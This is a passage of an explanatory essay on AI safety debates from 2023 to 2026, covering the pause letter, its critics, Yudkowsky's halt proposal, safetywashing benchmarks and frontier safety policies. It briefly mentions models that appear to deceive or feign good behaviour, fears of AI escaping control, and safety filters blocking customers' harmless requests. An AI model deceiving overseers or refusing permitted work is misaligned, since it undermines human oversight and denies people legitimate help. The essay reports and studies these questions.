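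Another reason was that careful developers who slowed down would only hand the lead to reckless ones. Grace answered that this depends on what the winner gets. In an ordinary arms race, each side does better by building the weapon, whatever the other does. But if building the machine is likely to kill everyone, including its makers, a country gains nothing by building it first and has a selfish reason to stop. This argument depends on the estimate of the risk, because a government that thinks the danger is one in a thousand will still want to win.

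Grace also argued that slowing AI down did not require a world government or a total ban. Researchers could choose other projects, laboratories could publish less, and governments could regulate computing hardware. Joy had called for giving up whole fields of knowledge, but Grace described many smaller actions, some of which an individual could take without permission. She did not claim to know that slowing AI down would be right, but she wanted people who believed that AI might kill everyone to work out whether it was possible before they ruled it out.

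## 2023: the call for a pause and the complaint that it offered no solution

In December 2022 Katja Grace was still trying to persuade people who feared AI that slowing it down was worth discussing. OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March 2023. About a week later the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2015 letter on research priorities, published another open letter asking for a slowdown, and thousands of people signed it that spring.

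### What the pause letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a public and verifiable pause that included all the key developers. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit the results. The letter also made seven requests on governance, including new regulators and public money for safety research.

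The signatories said they did not want to pause AI development in general. Researchers could keep working on existing systems, and the signatories urged them to make those systems more accurate, easier to interpret and more robust. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures. One signatory was Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009 and once found such warnings too alarmist.

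The letter based part of its request on a recent statement by OpenAI. The company had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to agree to limit the growth of the computing power they used. The letter quoted this and added, "That point is now."

The letter was less precise about where the pause would begin. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethical scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute replied in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the computing power used in training is a good proxy for a system's power, so the pause could cover training runs above some threshold, but it didn't give a figure.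 OpenAI had not published how much computing power it used to train GPT-4, so a rival that wanted to comply would have had to guess the threshold.

It was also unclear when the pause would end. The letter set a minimum of six months, but the institute later described a pause that would last until laboratories had protocols to ensure that their systems were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a phrase from criminal trials. The letter had cited as a precedent an international principle that AI systems should not pose an "unreasonable safety risk", which is a much easier test to pass. A pause that can end only when somebody proves a language model safe may last for many years, so it is a much less modest request than a pause with a fixed end date.

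### Policymaking in the Pause

On 12 April the Future of Life Institute published *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), which turned most of the letter's requests about governance into recommendations. The table compares the two documents.

| Request in the letter | Recommendation in the policy paper |
|---|---|
| Regulators dedicated to AI | National agencies with power to demand impact assessments and act on them |
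| Tracking of capable systems and computing power | A risk assessment before a developer gets access to large amounts of computing power |
| Auditing and certification | Independent auditors certify high-risk systems before release |
| Liability for harm | Developers of general-purpose systems pay for harm even if they were not careless |
| Watermarks and proof of origin | Watermarks inside models to help trace leaks; standards for identifying synthetic content; laws that make chatbots disclose what they are |
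| Public money for safety research | At least 25% of the resources of any new national AI laboratory |
| Institutions to cope with economic and political disruption | None |

The institute gave a detailed recommendation on computing power. Training a model like GPT-4 took thousands of specialised chips running for months, and their supply chain is highly centralised, so governments can monitor computing power more easily than data, talent or algorithms. Before getting access to that much hardware, a developer would have to assess the planned system's risks and explain how it would reduce them. Chip suppliers and cloud companies would verify their customers' identities, governments would monitor data centres, and software inside the chips could alert a regulator to an unauthorised training run. American export controls already required licences to sell many of these components to certain countries,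 but companies there had got round the controls by renting computing power from cloud providers, a loophole the institute wanted to close.

The auditing scheme borrowed from the European Union's draft AI Act, which required developers of high-risk systems to show before release that they met common standards. The American framework was voluntary, and the institute objected that it let an organisation "accept" risks it was creating for everyone else. On research, the institute contrasted nearly $100 billion of private investment in AI in 2022 with an estimate that about 100 people worldwide were working full time on making AI safe, although it noted that the number was probably higher.

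These are safety measures in the ordinary sense, since each sets out what a government or a company should do about a stated risk. The claim that the signatories proposed nothing was false even before the policy paper appeared, because the letter contained the list. A critic could fairly say that the recommendations did not need the pause, and could support all of them while thinking the pause pointless. The institute wanted the pause to "hold the moving target still" while governments caught up, but it offered them the recommendations whether or not the laboratories stopped, and it admitted that six months might not be enough to carry them out.

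### Ng and LeCun: safety research instead of a pause

Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, held an online discussion on 7 April, *Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea* (2023). In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, Ng said that doubling down on AI safety felt "more constructive than proposing a blanket pause". He thought this work was going well. Models trained to follow instructions were much less toxic than the raw language models that preceded them, although they still made things up. The proposals he considered constructive included more safety research, perhaps more transparency and auditing, and public funding for basic AI research.

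The letter had asked for auditing and for public funding of safety research, so Ng's alternative to it included several things its signatories also wanted. A pause also would not have prevented the progress he described, which came largely from further training of existing models.

Other opponents of a pause had a better argument that it would hinder safety research. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, people who worried about advanced AI had no general system to experiment on, and they spent much of their time on theory and toy problems. If safety research needs capable models, a long halt could deprive researchers of them. The argument is much weaker against a six-month pause, because researchers had hardly begun to study GPT-4.

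Ng also thought a pause was unworkable. In his letter to readers the following week, *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, Ng (2023) wrote that it could work only if governments intervened, which would be even worse for competition and innovation. The institute answered that the companies might want to pause but feared losing ground to one another, and that a public commitment by all of them would remove that pressure. It added that few developers could train such models, and that six months was too short for other countries to catch up.

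Ng's prediction was right. On 30 May, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI on a Statement on AI Risk and Next Steps* (2023) reported "no hint of a pause" and said that competition had intensified. When the six months ran out in September, the institute published another appeal, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). A pause may still have been possible, since no government tried to impose one. But anyone who asks competitors to stop together needs a way to get them to agree, and the letter offered only the threat of a moratorium that its signatories could not impose.

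Ng and LeCun both expected human-level AI to take decades. Ng said a short pause at the start of a fifty-year journey would hardly help. He also worried that it would delay valuable applications in education and health care. These objections are somewhat at odds, because a pause too short to help much would also do little harm. Companies could have kept building on GPT-4 throughout, and only applications that needed a more powerful model would have had to wait.

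The main disagreement became clear when Ng discussed the biologists' Asilomar conference of 1975, which the institute had cited as a precedent. Ng thought the conference's rules for containing research on recombinant DNA had been a good idea, because a new virus could escape and infect people, and no government could switch it off. He saw no realistic risk that an AI system would escape, perhaps for centuries, and he pointed out that governments could make companies shut down their servers. So he accepted restrictions on research when he could see a plausible path to disaster. Someone who saw such a path for AI could agree with him about viruses and still sign the letter.

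LeCun objected on principle to any delay in research. He called it "a new wave of obscurantism" and compared it to the Ottoman Empire's suppression of the printing press, which he blamed for that region's intellectual decline. But he supported regulating products that endanger the public, as governments do with drugs and aircraft. When an audience member asked what would justify a pause, he said that a product should not be deployed if a small trial revealed real harm.

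In the same discussion he described OpenAI's work on GPT-4 as product development, not research. By that account, the training runs covered by the letter were closer to the product work he thought governments might regulate than to the research he wanted to protect. He could still have answered that a model harms nobody until a company deploys it, though people who fear losing control of AI dispute that.

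### The turbojet argument

LeCun repeated another argument in several forms that year. In the discussion with Ng, he asked how anyone could design seat belts for a car that did not exist, or a safe jet engine before the invention of the aeroplane. At a press event in Paris in June, he compared worrying about the safety of human-level AI to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). Nobody had invented the turbojet yet, and engineers later made it extremely reliable.

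The argument is partly sound. Safety engineers work on the details of a design, and nobody had a design for superintelligent AI. Even if nobody can say today how to make such a machine safe, someone may be able to later. LeCun gave the fullest version of the argument in TIME's *Yann LeCun*. Any layman can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, he said, but designing a reliable one takes expertise. He also thought it absurd to suppose that developers would switch on an untested superintelligence, just as nobody in 1960 would have put a thousand people on the first transatlantic jet and hoped for the best.

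In a note to this passage, TIME's editors pointed out that the trial and error behind today's aviation safety had killed thousands of passengers. Airlines could learn from each crash because it killed only people on board and on the ground. Those who would treat AI differently argue that the first serious failure of a sufficiently powerful system might leave nobody to learn from it. LeCun thought that current systems could not cause such a failure and that future ones would not, because he believed that the desire to dominate comes from evolution and that machines would not have it. Whether engineers can rely on trial and error therefore depends on how dangerous AI could become, a dispute that the history of aviation cannot settle.

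People who warn about superintelligent AI cannot be expected to offer a solution if it is too early for anyone to know how to make it safe. Yet LeCun told TIME that critics who call AI unsafe are naive, and that even Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, could not imagine how to make such systems safe. In the same interview he proposed building objectives into a system so firmly that it could not produce an output that broke them, and he compared writing these guardrails to writing laws for people. His proposal was itself premature under the turbojet argument, because it was research for a machine that did not exist.

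LeCun also told his audience in Paris that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it". The signatories of the pause letter had written that developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident that the risks would be manageable. LeCun trusted engineers to notice the danger and stop, whereas the signatories wanted laboratories to satisfy outside auditors before continuing. Both assumed that stopping is sometimes the right safety measure.

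### Hype and present harms

Other critics thought the letter warned about the wrong things. Its first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four responded on 31 March in a statement from the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru had founded. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals (DAIR, 2023).

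They argued that phrases such as "powerful digital minds" exaggerate what the systems can do and encourage people to trust them uncritically. Such phrases also make the machine seem responsible for what happens, when the company that built it is responsible. Readers imagining a future apocalypse or utopia, they said, pay less attention to the people whom companies are harming now, including workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems, artists whose work companies take without payment, and immigrants facing automated border controls. They wanted laws that would force companies to document and disclose their training data and model designs, and they wanted those most affected to have a say.

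The critics exaggerated when they wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. Its signatories had asked about propaganda, untruth and lost jobs, and had proposed watermarks and liability. But they had written nothing about the exploitation of workers or the taking of data, as the critics rightly noted. The institute answered that present and future harms were "not mutually exclusive challenges" and that it had supported laws against both. This is true of policy, because a liability law can cover both a biased hiring system and a dangerous future one. Researchers later ran experiments to test whether the two kinds of harm compete for attention.

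Ng also thought that talk of doom was hype, and he recommended Bender's line-by-line criticism of the letter to his readers. But he feared that the letter would slow down a wonderful technology, while Bender and her co-authors wanted governments to restrain the companies developing it. They denied that the race to build larger models was inevitable and called it a series of decisions driven by profit. The signatories agreed with them on this.

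### Yudkowsky's shutdown

On 29 March, while the letter was in the news, TIME published Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023). Yudkowsky thought a six-month moratorium was better than none and respected those who had signed the letter, but he had not signed because he thought it was "asking for too little to solve" the problem. He expected that making superintelligent AI safe would take much longer than six months, perhaps decades, so he wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt.

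Yudkowsky proposed specific measures, which Data Center Dynamics' *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike* quoted at length. Governments would shut down all the large clusters of chips used to train AI and cap the computing power anyone could use for a training run, with no exemptions for governments or militaries. They would lower the cap over the years as algorithms became more efficient. Countries would sign agreements to keep the work from moving abroad and would track every such chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he accepted that this policy would carry some risk of nuclear war.

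| | Pause letter | Yudkowsky's article |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All large training runs |
| How long | At least six months | Indefinitely |
| Who acts first | AI laboratories | Governments |
| Enforcement | A government moratorium if the laboratories delay | Tracking of chips, treaties and, if necessary, force |

Yudkowsky's article does offer a proposal, and it covers enforcement in more detail than the letter does. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* made a more serious charge, that he wanted readers to fear a hypothetical danger more than the nuclear war his prescriptions might cause. As with other charges of extremism, whether this one is fair depends almost entirely on the size of the danger. If Yudkowsky's estimate is right, even a considerable risk of war might be worth taking, but if LeCun's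 is right, enforcing the halt would be far more dangerous than the AI.

The article calls for cooperation between all the major powers but says little about how to get it, beyond convincing their leaders that everyone will otherwise die. This is a weakness however likely that outcome is. Advocates of a halt later tried to address it with draft treaties.

The two appeals were easy to confuse because they appeared in the same week. Stuart Russell, who had signed the letter, said in the World Economic Forum's *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About* that there was a lot of misunderstanding and that some people took the letter for a ban on AI research. LeCun was arguing against such a ban, which no signatory had asked for, when he told his audience that harm from one product would not justify stopping all research.

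### Two warnings without a measure

Two other warnings that spring proposed no measures. One was the single-sentence statement on extinction that the Center for AI Safety published on 30 May, which compared the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed, as did executives from Microsoft and Google, but no Meta executives did.

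The statement deliberately offered no remedy. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the New York Times that it was short so that experts who might disagree about specifics could unite behind it, according to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*. The preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), said that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that the organisers hoped to "open up discussion". In his announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, Hendrycks said he hoped the subject would become acceptable in mainstream debate. He told Vincent, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

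The plan did get heads of competing companies and academics who wanted to stop those companies to sign the same sentence. Most of the executives would have refused to sign if it had called for a pause, and many of the academics would have refused if it had promised to continue development. But because the sentence committed signers to neither, an executive could sign it and change nothing. On the day the statement appeared, the Future of Life Institute complained that the companies' efforts had accelerated.

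The other warning came from Hinton, who resigned from Google so that he could speak openly about the risks of AI. He said publicly that he had no solution to offer. Because he had no proposal, rather than leaving one out to unite people who disagreed, his warning is the better test of whether a warning needs to include a remedy.

### "No remedy, therefore alarmist"

The complaint against Hinton would be that he is an alarmist because he warns of a catastrophe but cannot say how to prevent it. Lacking a remedy is not in itself evidence of exaggeration, so the argument needs another premise, and there are several possible ones.

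A critic could say that anyone who really believed in the danger would be working on a solution, so those who aren't may be insincere. This argument has some force against executives who signed the extinction statement and went on building more powerful models. They might reply that they were also paying for safety research, or that a competitor would take their place if they stopped, but it is still fair to question their sincerity. The argument has little force against Hinton, who gave up a job at Google so that he could speak about the danger.

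Perhaps people who understand a danger well enough to judge it usually know something about how to reduce it. That is often true of familiar machines. A mechanic who says that a car is unsafe but has no idea what would fix it may not have found the fault. But LeCun's turbojet argument implies that even the best engineers cannot know the remedy in advance for a machine that nobody has designed yet. Hinton had helped invent the methods behind these AI systems, so his inability to say how to control them is a reason for some concern, though a weak one, because LeCun had similar expertise and thought the problem could be solved.

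A third possibility is that a warning without a remedy is useless, and that spreading useless fear is a kind of alarmism. This is partly right, because people who hear only that they may all die, and not what they could do about it, have little reason to act and may become miserable or fatalistic. Researchers on fear appeals use the term *efficacy information* for the part of a warning that tells people what they can do and that it will work, and experiments have examined the effects of leaving it out. Anyone who publishes a warning ought to consider those effects, but a warning can be useless and still be true, just as a diagnosis of an incurable disease can be correct.

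Her warning is still useful, because the city can strengthen its buildings even if she doesn't know how. Discovering a danger and reducing it often take different skills, so Hinton's lack of a solution was a good reason for other people to look for one. Reducing the danger from AI may require lawyers, diplomats and chip designers, who won't start work until somebody convinces them that there is a problem.

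Agreement on the danger may also have to come before agreement on a measure. Yudkowsky said that a request as large as his could succeed only if policymakers first understood what he thought would happen without it. Small measures don't need such agreement. A government can fund safety research even if half its ministers doubt the danger, but it won't close data centres while they do. A critic who demands a measure before there is agreement on the danger therefore makes it hard for anyone to argue for a large one.

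This defence of bare warnings works only for a time. The Center for AI Safety wanted to open a discussion, and once people are discussing the subject, they will reasonably ask what the signatories want them to do. By the end of 2023, "it can be difficult to voice concerns" was no longer much of an excuse for a one-sentence statement. Hendrycks had proposals of his own, but the other signatories had not endorsed them by signing.

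Insisting that every warning come with a remedy would also distort which dangers people report. Someone who found a problem with no known solution would have to keep quiet or invent a remedy, so the public would hear most about the dangers that are easiest to fix.

The complaint is also odd because AI, unlike an earthquake, is something people build. Every warning about it therefore implies at least one possible remedy, which is to build less of it or build it more slowly. LeCun mentioned this remedy himself in Paris. Critics who say a warning offers no solution usually mean it offers none that lets development continue. They may have good reasons to insist on such a solution, since the benefits Ng described are real. But they should argue for that requirement openly. Otherwise they can dismiss a bare warning because it has no remedy and then dismiss the pause because it is the wrong kind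 of remedy.

### Crawford's solutionism

In 2023, Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technological progress, described two camps in the debate, one pessimistic to the point of fatalism, which stressed the dangers of AI and called for it to slow down or stop, and one optimistic to the point of complacency, which dismissed the risks. He recommended that both adopt *solutionism*, which means openly admitting that a technology has risks, looking for them eagerly, and then making a plan to solve them.

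Crawford addressed the optimists with examples from history. Early cars had no seat belts, and many of the first X-ray technicians lost their hands to radiation because they worked without shielding. Inventors learned from such disasters, but they introduced protection only after people had been hurt. During the twentieth century societies began to demand more care beforehand, so companies now test drugs before selling them and builders must meet a code before anyone moves in. Crawford counted this change as progress in itself. It is also an answer to LeCun, who had told his audience that AI would become safer step by step, as cars and aircraft had. Cars and aircraft did become safer that way, but people later decided that they no longer wanted to learn about new drugs by the same process.

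He thought that an obsession with safety had stunted nuclear power and delayed medical treatments, and he recalled a commentator in 1820s Britain who hoped that Parliament would limit trains to eight or nine miles an hour. He warned that businesses seeking to block competitors like to join forces with people who are sincerely afraid. But he also told optimists that they would lose credibility if they dismissed the risks. He argued that frightened people look for solutions, and that if nobody offers one that allows AI development to continue, they will adopt another.

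By this standard, much of the 2023 debate looks better than either side admitted. The institute's plan to monitor computing power and LeCun's proposal for hard-wired guardrails are both solutionist, whether or not they would work. Ng acknowledged bias, job losses and the concentration of power as real problems and wanted people to work on them, but he did not extend this to the risk of losing control. Hinton took Crawford's first step, admitting the problem, but left the solution to others.

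The standard is less neutral about halts. Crawford wanted people to look for risks in order to make technology safer, not to slow or stop progress. This assumes that a solution compatible with continued development exists and that somebody will find it in time. Yudkowsky denied both. The pause letter falls in between, because its signatories wanted to stop one kind of training while they worked out how to resume it. Solutionism is compatible with such a pause if the pause gives people time to solve the problem.

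One reader objected that Crawford had not engaged with people who believe AI will probably kill everyone, and asked what benefits they were supposed to weigh against that. Crawford replied that he had written the essay for a different audience, people inclined to dismiss any concern about AI safety.

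## 2023 to 2026: tests for whether a safety measure is real

Crawford wanted people who worry about AI to propose solutions, but a supposed solution can be ordinary product development labeled as safety work, or a promise that a company drops once it becomes expensive to keep. From 2023 on, people in the field found ways to detect both. Researchers checked whether safety tests measure anything besides general ability. Companies published the conditions under which they would add safeguards or stop, and California's legislature tried to make some of those promises mandatory.

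### Safetywashing

A *benchmark* is a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing AI models. Developers often cite a better score on a safety benchmark as evidence that a new model is safer. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether this follows. A larger model usually knows more and reasons better, so it may do well on a "safety" test even if nobody has worked on making it safer. A company that advertises such a result as progress in safety is safetywashing, whether or not it means to mislead.

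The researchers, most of whom worked at the Center for AI Safety, first needed a single number for how capable a model is. They put the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics in a table *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that easy and hard tests would count equally. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then gave them the set of weights, PC₁, that spreads the models out most. The capability score of model *i*, (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ, is the sum of its rescaled results, each multiplied by the weight for that benchmark.

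If there were only two benchmarks and the same models tended to do well on both, each benchmark would have a weight of about 0.71. A model one standard deviation above average on both would score about 1.4, and a model one standard deviation above average on one and one below on the other would score 0. In the real data, this single score accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. Mixtral 8x22B, a large model, scored 4.85, and a tiny version of Qwen 1.5 scored −7.56.

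The researchers then compared the order of the models by capability with their order on each safety benchmark. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which for data without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 1 if the two orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Here is an example with five invented models.

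| Model | Rank for capability | Rank on a truthfulness quiz | Rank for resisting misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 4 |

On the quiz, only B and C change places, so Σ*d*² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. The models' capability ranking nearly predicts their quiz ranking, so the quiz adds little. For resistance to misuse, Σ*d*² is 22 and ρ is −0.1, so that test measures something capability does not predict.

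To decide how high a correlation must be before it is suspicious, Ren and colleagues noted that mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission exams, correlate at 81.5%, and that their own capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. They treated anything below 40% as low. The table shows some of their results for chat models. Higher scores mean safer on every benchmark.

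| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on scalable oversight | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
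| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite trick prompts | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capability. The researchers examined two benchmarks for scalable oversight, one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and both were tests of general ability. Supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor is still a real problem, but better scores on these benchmarks are not evidence of progress on it.

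It was hard to predict which benchmarks would fail. People had argued that resistance to deliberate attacks is separate from intelligence, just as a person's tolerance for poison is. This held for jailbreaks, but an older benchmark of deliberately difficult questions had a correlation of 81.5% with capability. The models that scored highest on knowledge of ethics did not behave best in tests of their conduct, and more capable models flattered users more.

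A benchmark can mislead even when its formula looks sensible. A weather forecaster is well *calibrated* if it rains on 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain. The Brier score is a common measure of calibration, and lower is better. For a model that always reports confidence *c* and is right with frequency *p*, the score is (*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time and always reports certainty is overconfident but scores better, at 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, because the second term rewards accuracy. Among the chat models, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure without that term.

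Safety training at rich companies cannot fully explain the correlations between safety scores and capability. These companies build the most capable models and can also afford the most safety training, so their models could score well on both counts for separate reasons. But Ren and colleagues also tested base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into chat assistants, and TruthfulQA still had a correlation of 69.7% with capability.

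A high correlation also doesn't make a property unimportant. People need truthful answers from an AI system whether that truthfulness comes from safety research or from a larger model. The researchers concluded that if scaling will improve a property anyway, safety researchers should spend their time on problems that will remain. That is reasonable advice about priorities. A scientist could also use TruthfulQA fairly by keeping the model fixed and changing only the training method. The researchers accepted this but thought such rules were too easy to ignore. For example, one bias benchmark included a set of questions only for comparison, and Google DeepMind reported results on that set as a safety metric.

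The strongly negative results show a limit of the method. WMDP scores fall with capability about as closely as TruthfulQA scores rise with it, because a model that can answer more biology questions can also answer more about dangerous biology. Larger models do worse on WMDP, so a company can't use it for safetywashing, but its scores still depend heavily on general ability. The correlation is therefore more useful for checking whether a company could get credit for safety merely by building a bigger model than for checking whether a benchmark measures something distinct from general ability. The researchers took a low correlation as a sign that a benchmark does measure something distinct, but they warned that such a benchmark is not necessarily a good one.

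"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" suggested several causes of safetywashing besides public relations. People tend to assume that whatever a safety team publishes is safety research, and scientists have a reason to describe their work as safety research when they apply for grants. The paper recommended that anyone who creates a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, which takes little work. The recommendation is also relevant to the argument about constructive proposals. "More safety research", which Ng preferred to a pause in 2023, is too vague to assess until somebody specifies research that would achieve something a larger model would not.

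### What belongs to AI safety

Ren and colleagues wanted to define AI safety as a set of research goals measurably distinct from general progress in AI. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) proposed a broader definition, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They expected many researchers in the field to agree but found that, in practice, people often use a narrower definition.

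Some people confine AI safety to catastrophes that future systems might cause. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote mission statements and introductory texts that cite the danger of human disempowerment as the reason AI safety is needed. This definition marginalizes research on bias, privacy and misinformation, although that research also aims to reduce harm. Others treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which identifies hazards in machines such as aircraft, estimates how likely they are and recommends ways to reduce them. That definition can include present harms, but it leaves out work that doesn't use engineering methods, such as philosophical arguments about what an intelligent machine would want or a plan to license models according to the computing power behind them.

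Harding and Kirk-Giannini asked which definition would serve people best, a method philosophers call *conceptual engineering*. They did not claim that the broad definition describes how everyone uses the term. They wanted a definition that explains what existing research in the field has in common and helps to reduce harm. A definition can affect harm by influencing which projects get money and which experts governments consult. Harding and Kirk-Giannini concluded that researchers on social harms and researchers on catastrophes should work together more closely, and that governments should hear from both on AI safety.

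Proponents of the broad definition argued that it does not cover everything, because some ethical work on AI has aims other than safety, such as deciding who may legitimately hold power, getting justice for people AI has already harmed, or helping people to flourish.

The definition is also broad because it depends on what a project aims to do. A sincere but useless project therefore counts as AI safety, just as a useless rule can be a safety measure. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count scalable oversight as safety research because of its purpose, and Ren and colleagues could accept this while denying that its benchmarks show any success.

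The engineering definition treats safety work as improving a machine, so it excludes both calls to halt AI development and licensing schemes. Excluding these measures by definition doesn't show that they would fail to reduce harm.

### If-then commitments

AI companies faced the complementary problem of promising precautions against dangers that did not yet exist. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He argued that even the most powerful models of the time could not yet help anyone cause a catastrophe with biological weapons or cyberattacks, but that their abilities might change quickly and unpredictably. In his standard form for these commitments, if a model has capability X, the company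 must have precautions Y in place and will delay if necessary until it does.

People can make such a promise without agreeing on how likely the danger is. Someone who is sure that no chatbot will ever help a terrorist make a virus gives up little by promising precautions in case one does. Karnofsky hoped that this would allow a much broader consensus than an immediate pause could.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, set a threshold for biological weapons in the second major version of its safety policy. A model reaches the threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such weapons. To test for this, the company can have novices attempt relevant tasks with and without the model and compare the results. If the model reaches the threshold, the company must install stronger safeguards, such as software that detects and blocks dangerous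 requests, and must protect the model's *weights*, the numbers that make it work, against theft. If the safeguards are not ready, the company must restrict the model or stop training.

By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies of roughly this kind. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared them.

| Element | Number of the 12 policies |
|---|---|
| Precautions when deploying a model | 12 |
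| Protection of the weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Evaluations that try to bring out a model's full ability | 7 |

So two-thirds of these companies had accepted in writing that stopping development could be the right precaution.

The promises were less firm than they appear from the numbers. Microsoft wrote that it would pause development and deployment if it could not sufficiently reduce a risk. Meta wrote that it would stop developing a model that reached the company's critical threshold if it could not reduce the danger. METR also counted Google DeepMind, which only gave examples of when it would consider further development acceptable. OpenAI promised to halt development of a model with "Critical" capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards, but left all final decisions to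 its leadership, including whether to accept any remaining risk.

A precise threshold can also be easy to meet. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, promised to deploy a system only if it was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Anyone can check such a promise, but it would allow xAI to deploy a model that lies in 49% of the test cases.

The essay *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* raises the separate problem that people may move their thresholds as models approach them. It asks what commitment a cautious person would have written in 2020, and suggests a promise to pause if AI systems appeared to deceive or to feign good behaviour. It argues that models have since done such things or come close. Nobody made that promise in 2020, so no company has broken it, but the exercise is a useful check on whether a company chose its threshold because of the danger or because no current model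 had reached it.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic adopted the first of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. The policy described the lower levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined.

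The policy changed what Anthropic did. In May 2025 the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that the risk of its models helping someone build a chemical or biological weapon was low. Karnofsky, who had joined that January to work on the policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that without something like the policy, Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks on these subjects. The work needed many departments that had other priorities. Engineers had to build the filters into the company's products, and other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked. Making the work a declared company goal made it harder for anyone to put off. Karnofsky was judging his own project, but he also admitted that he was unsure whether the result had been worth the effort.

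On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0, which dropped the pledge to pause. The company kept its existing safeguards but turned the stricter precautions for more dangerous models into recommendations for the whole industry. It would try to promote these recommendations but did not promise to follow them alone. Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0*.

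The tests proved much less decisive than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But doing well on such tests does not show that a model would help someone make a weapon in a real laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a study ends, more powerful models exist. The company had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade rivals and governments to act, but it could not persuade them with evidence that left its own staff uncertain.

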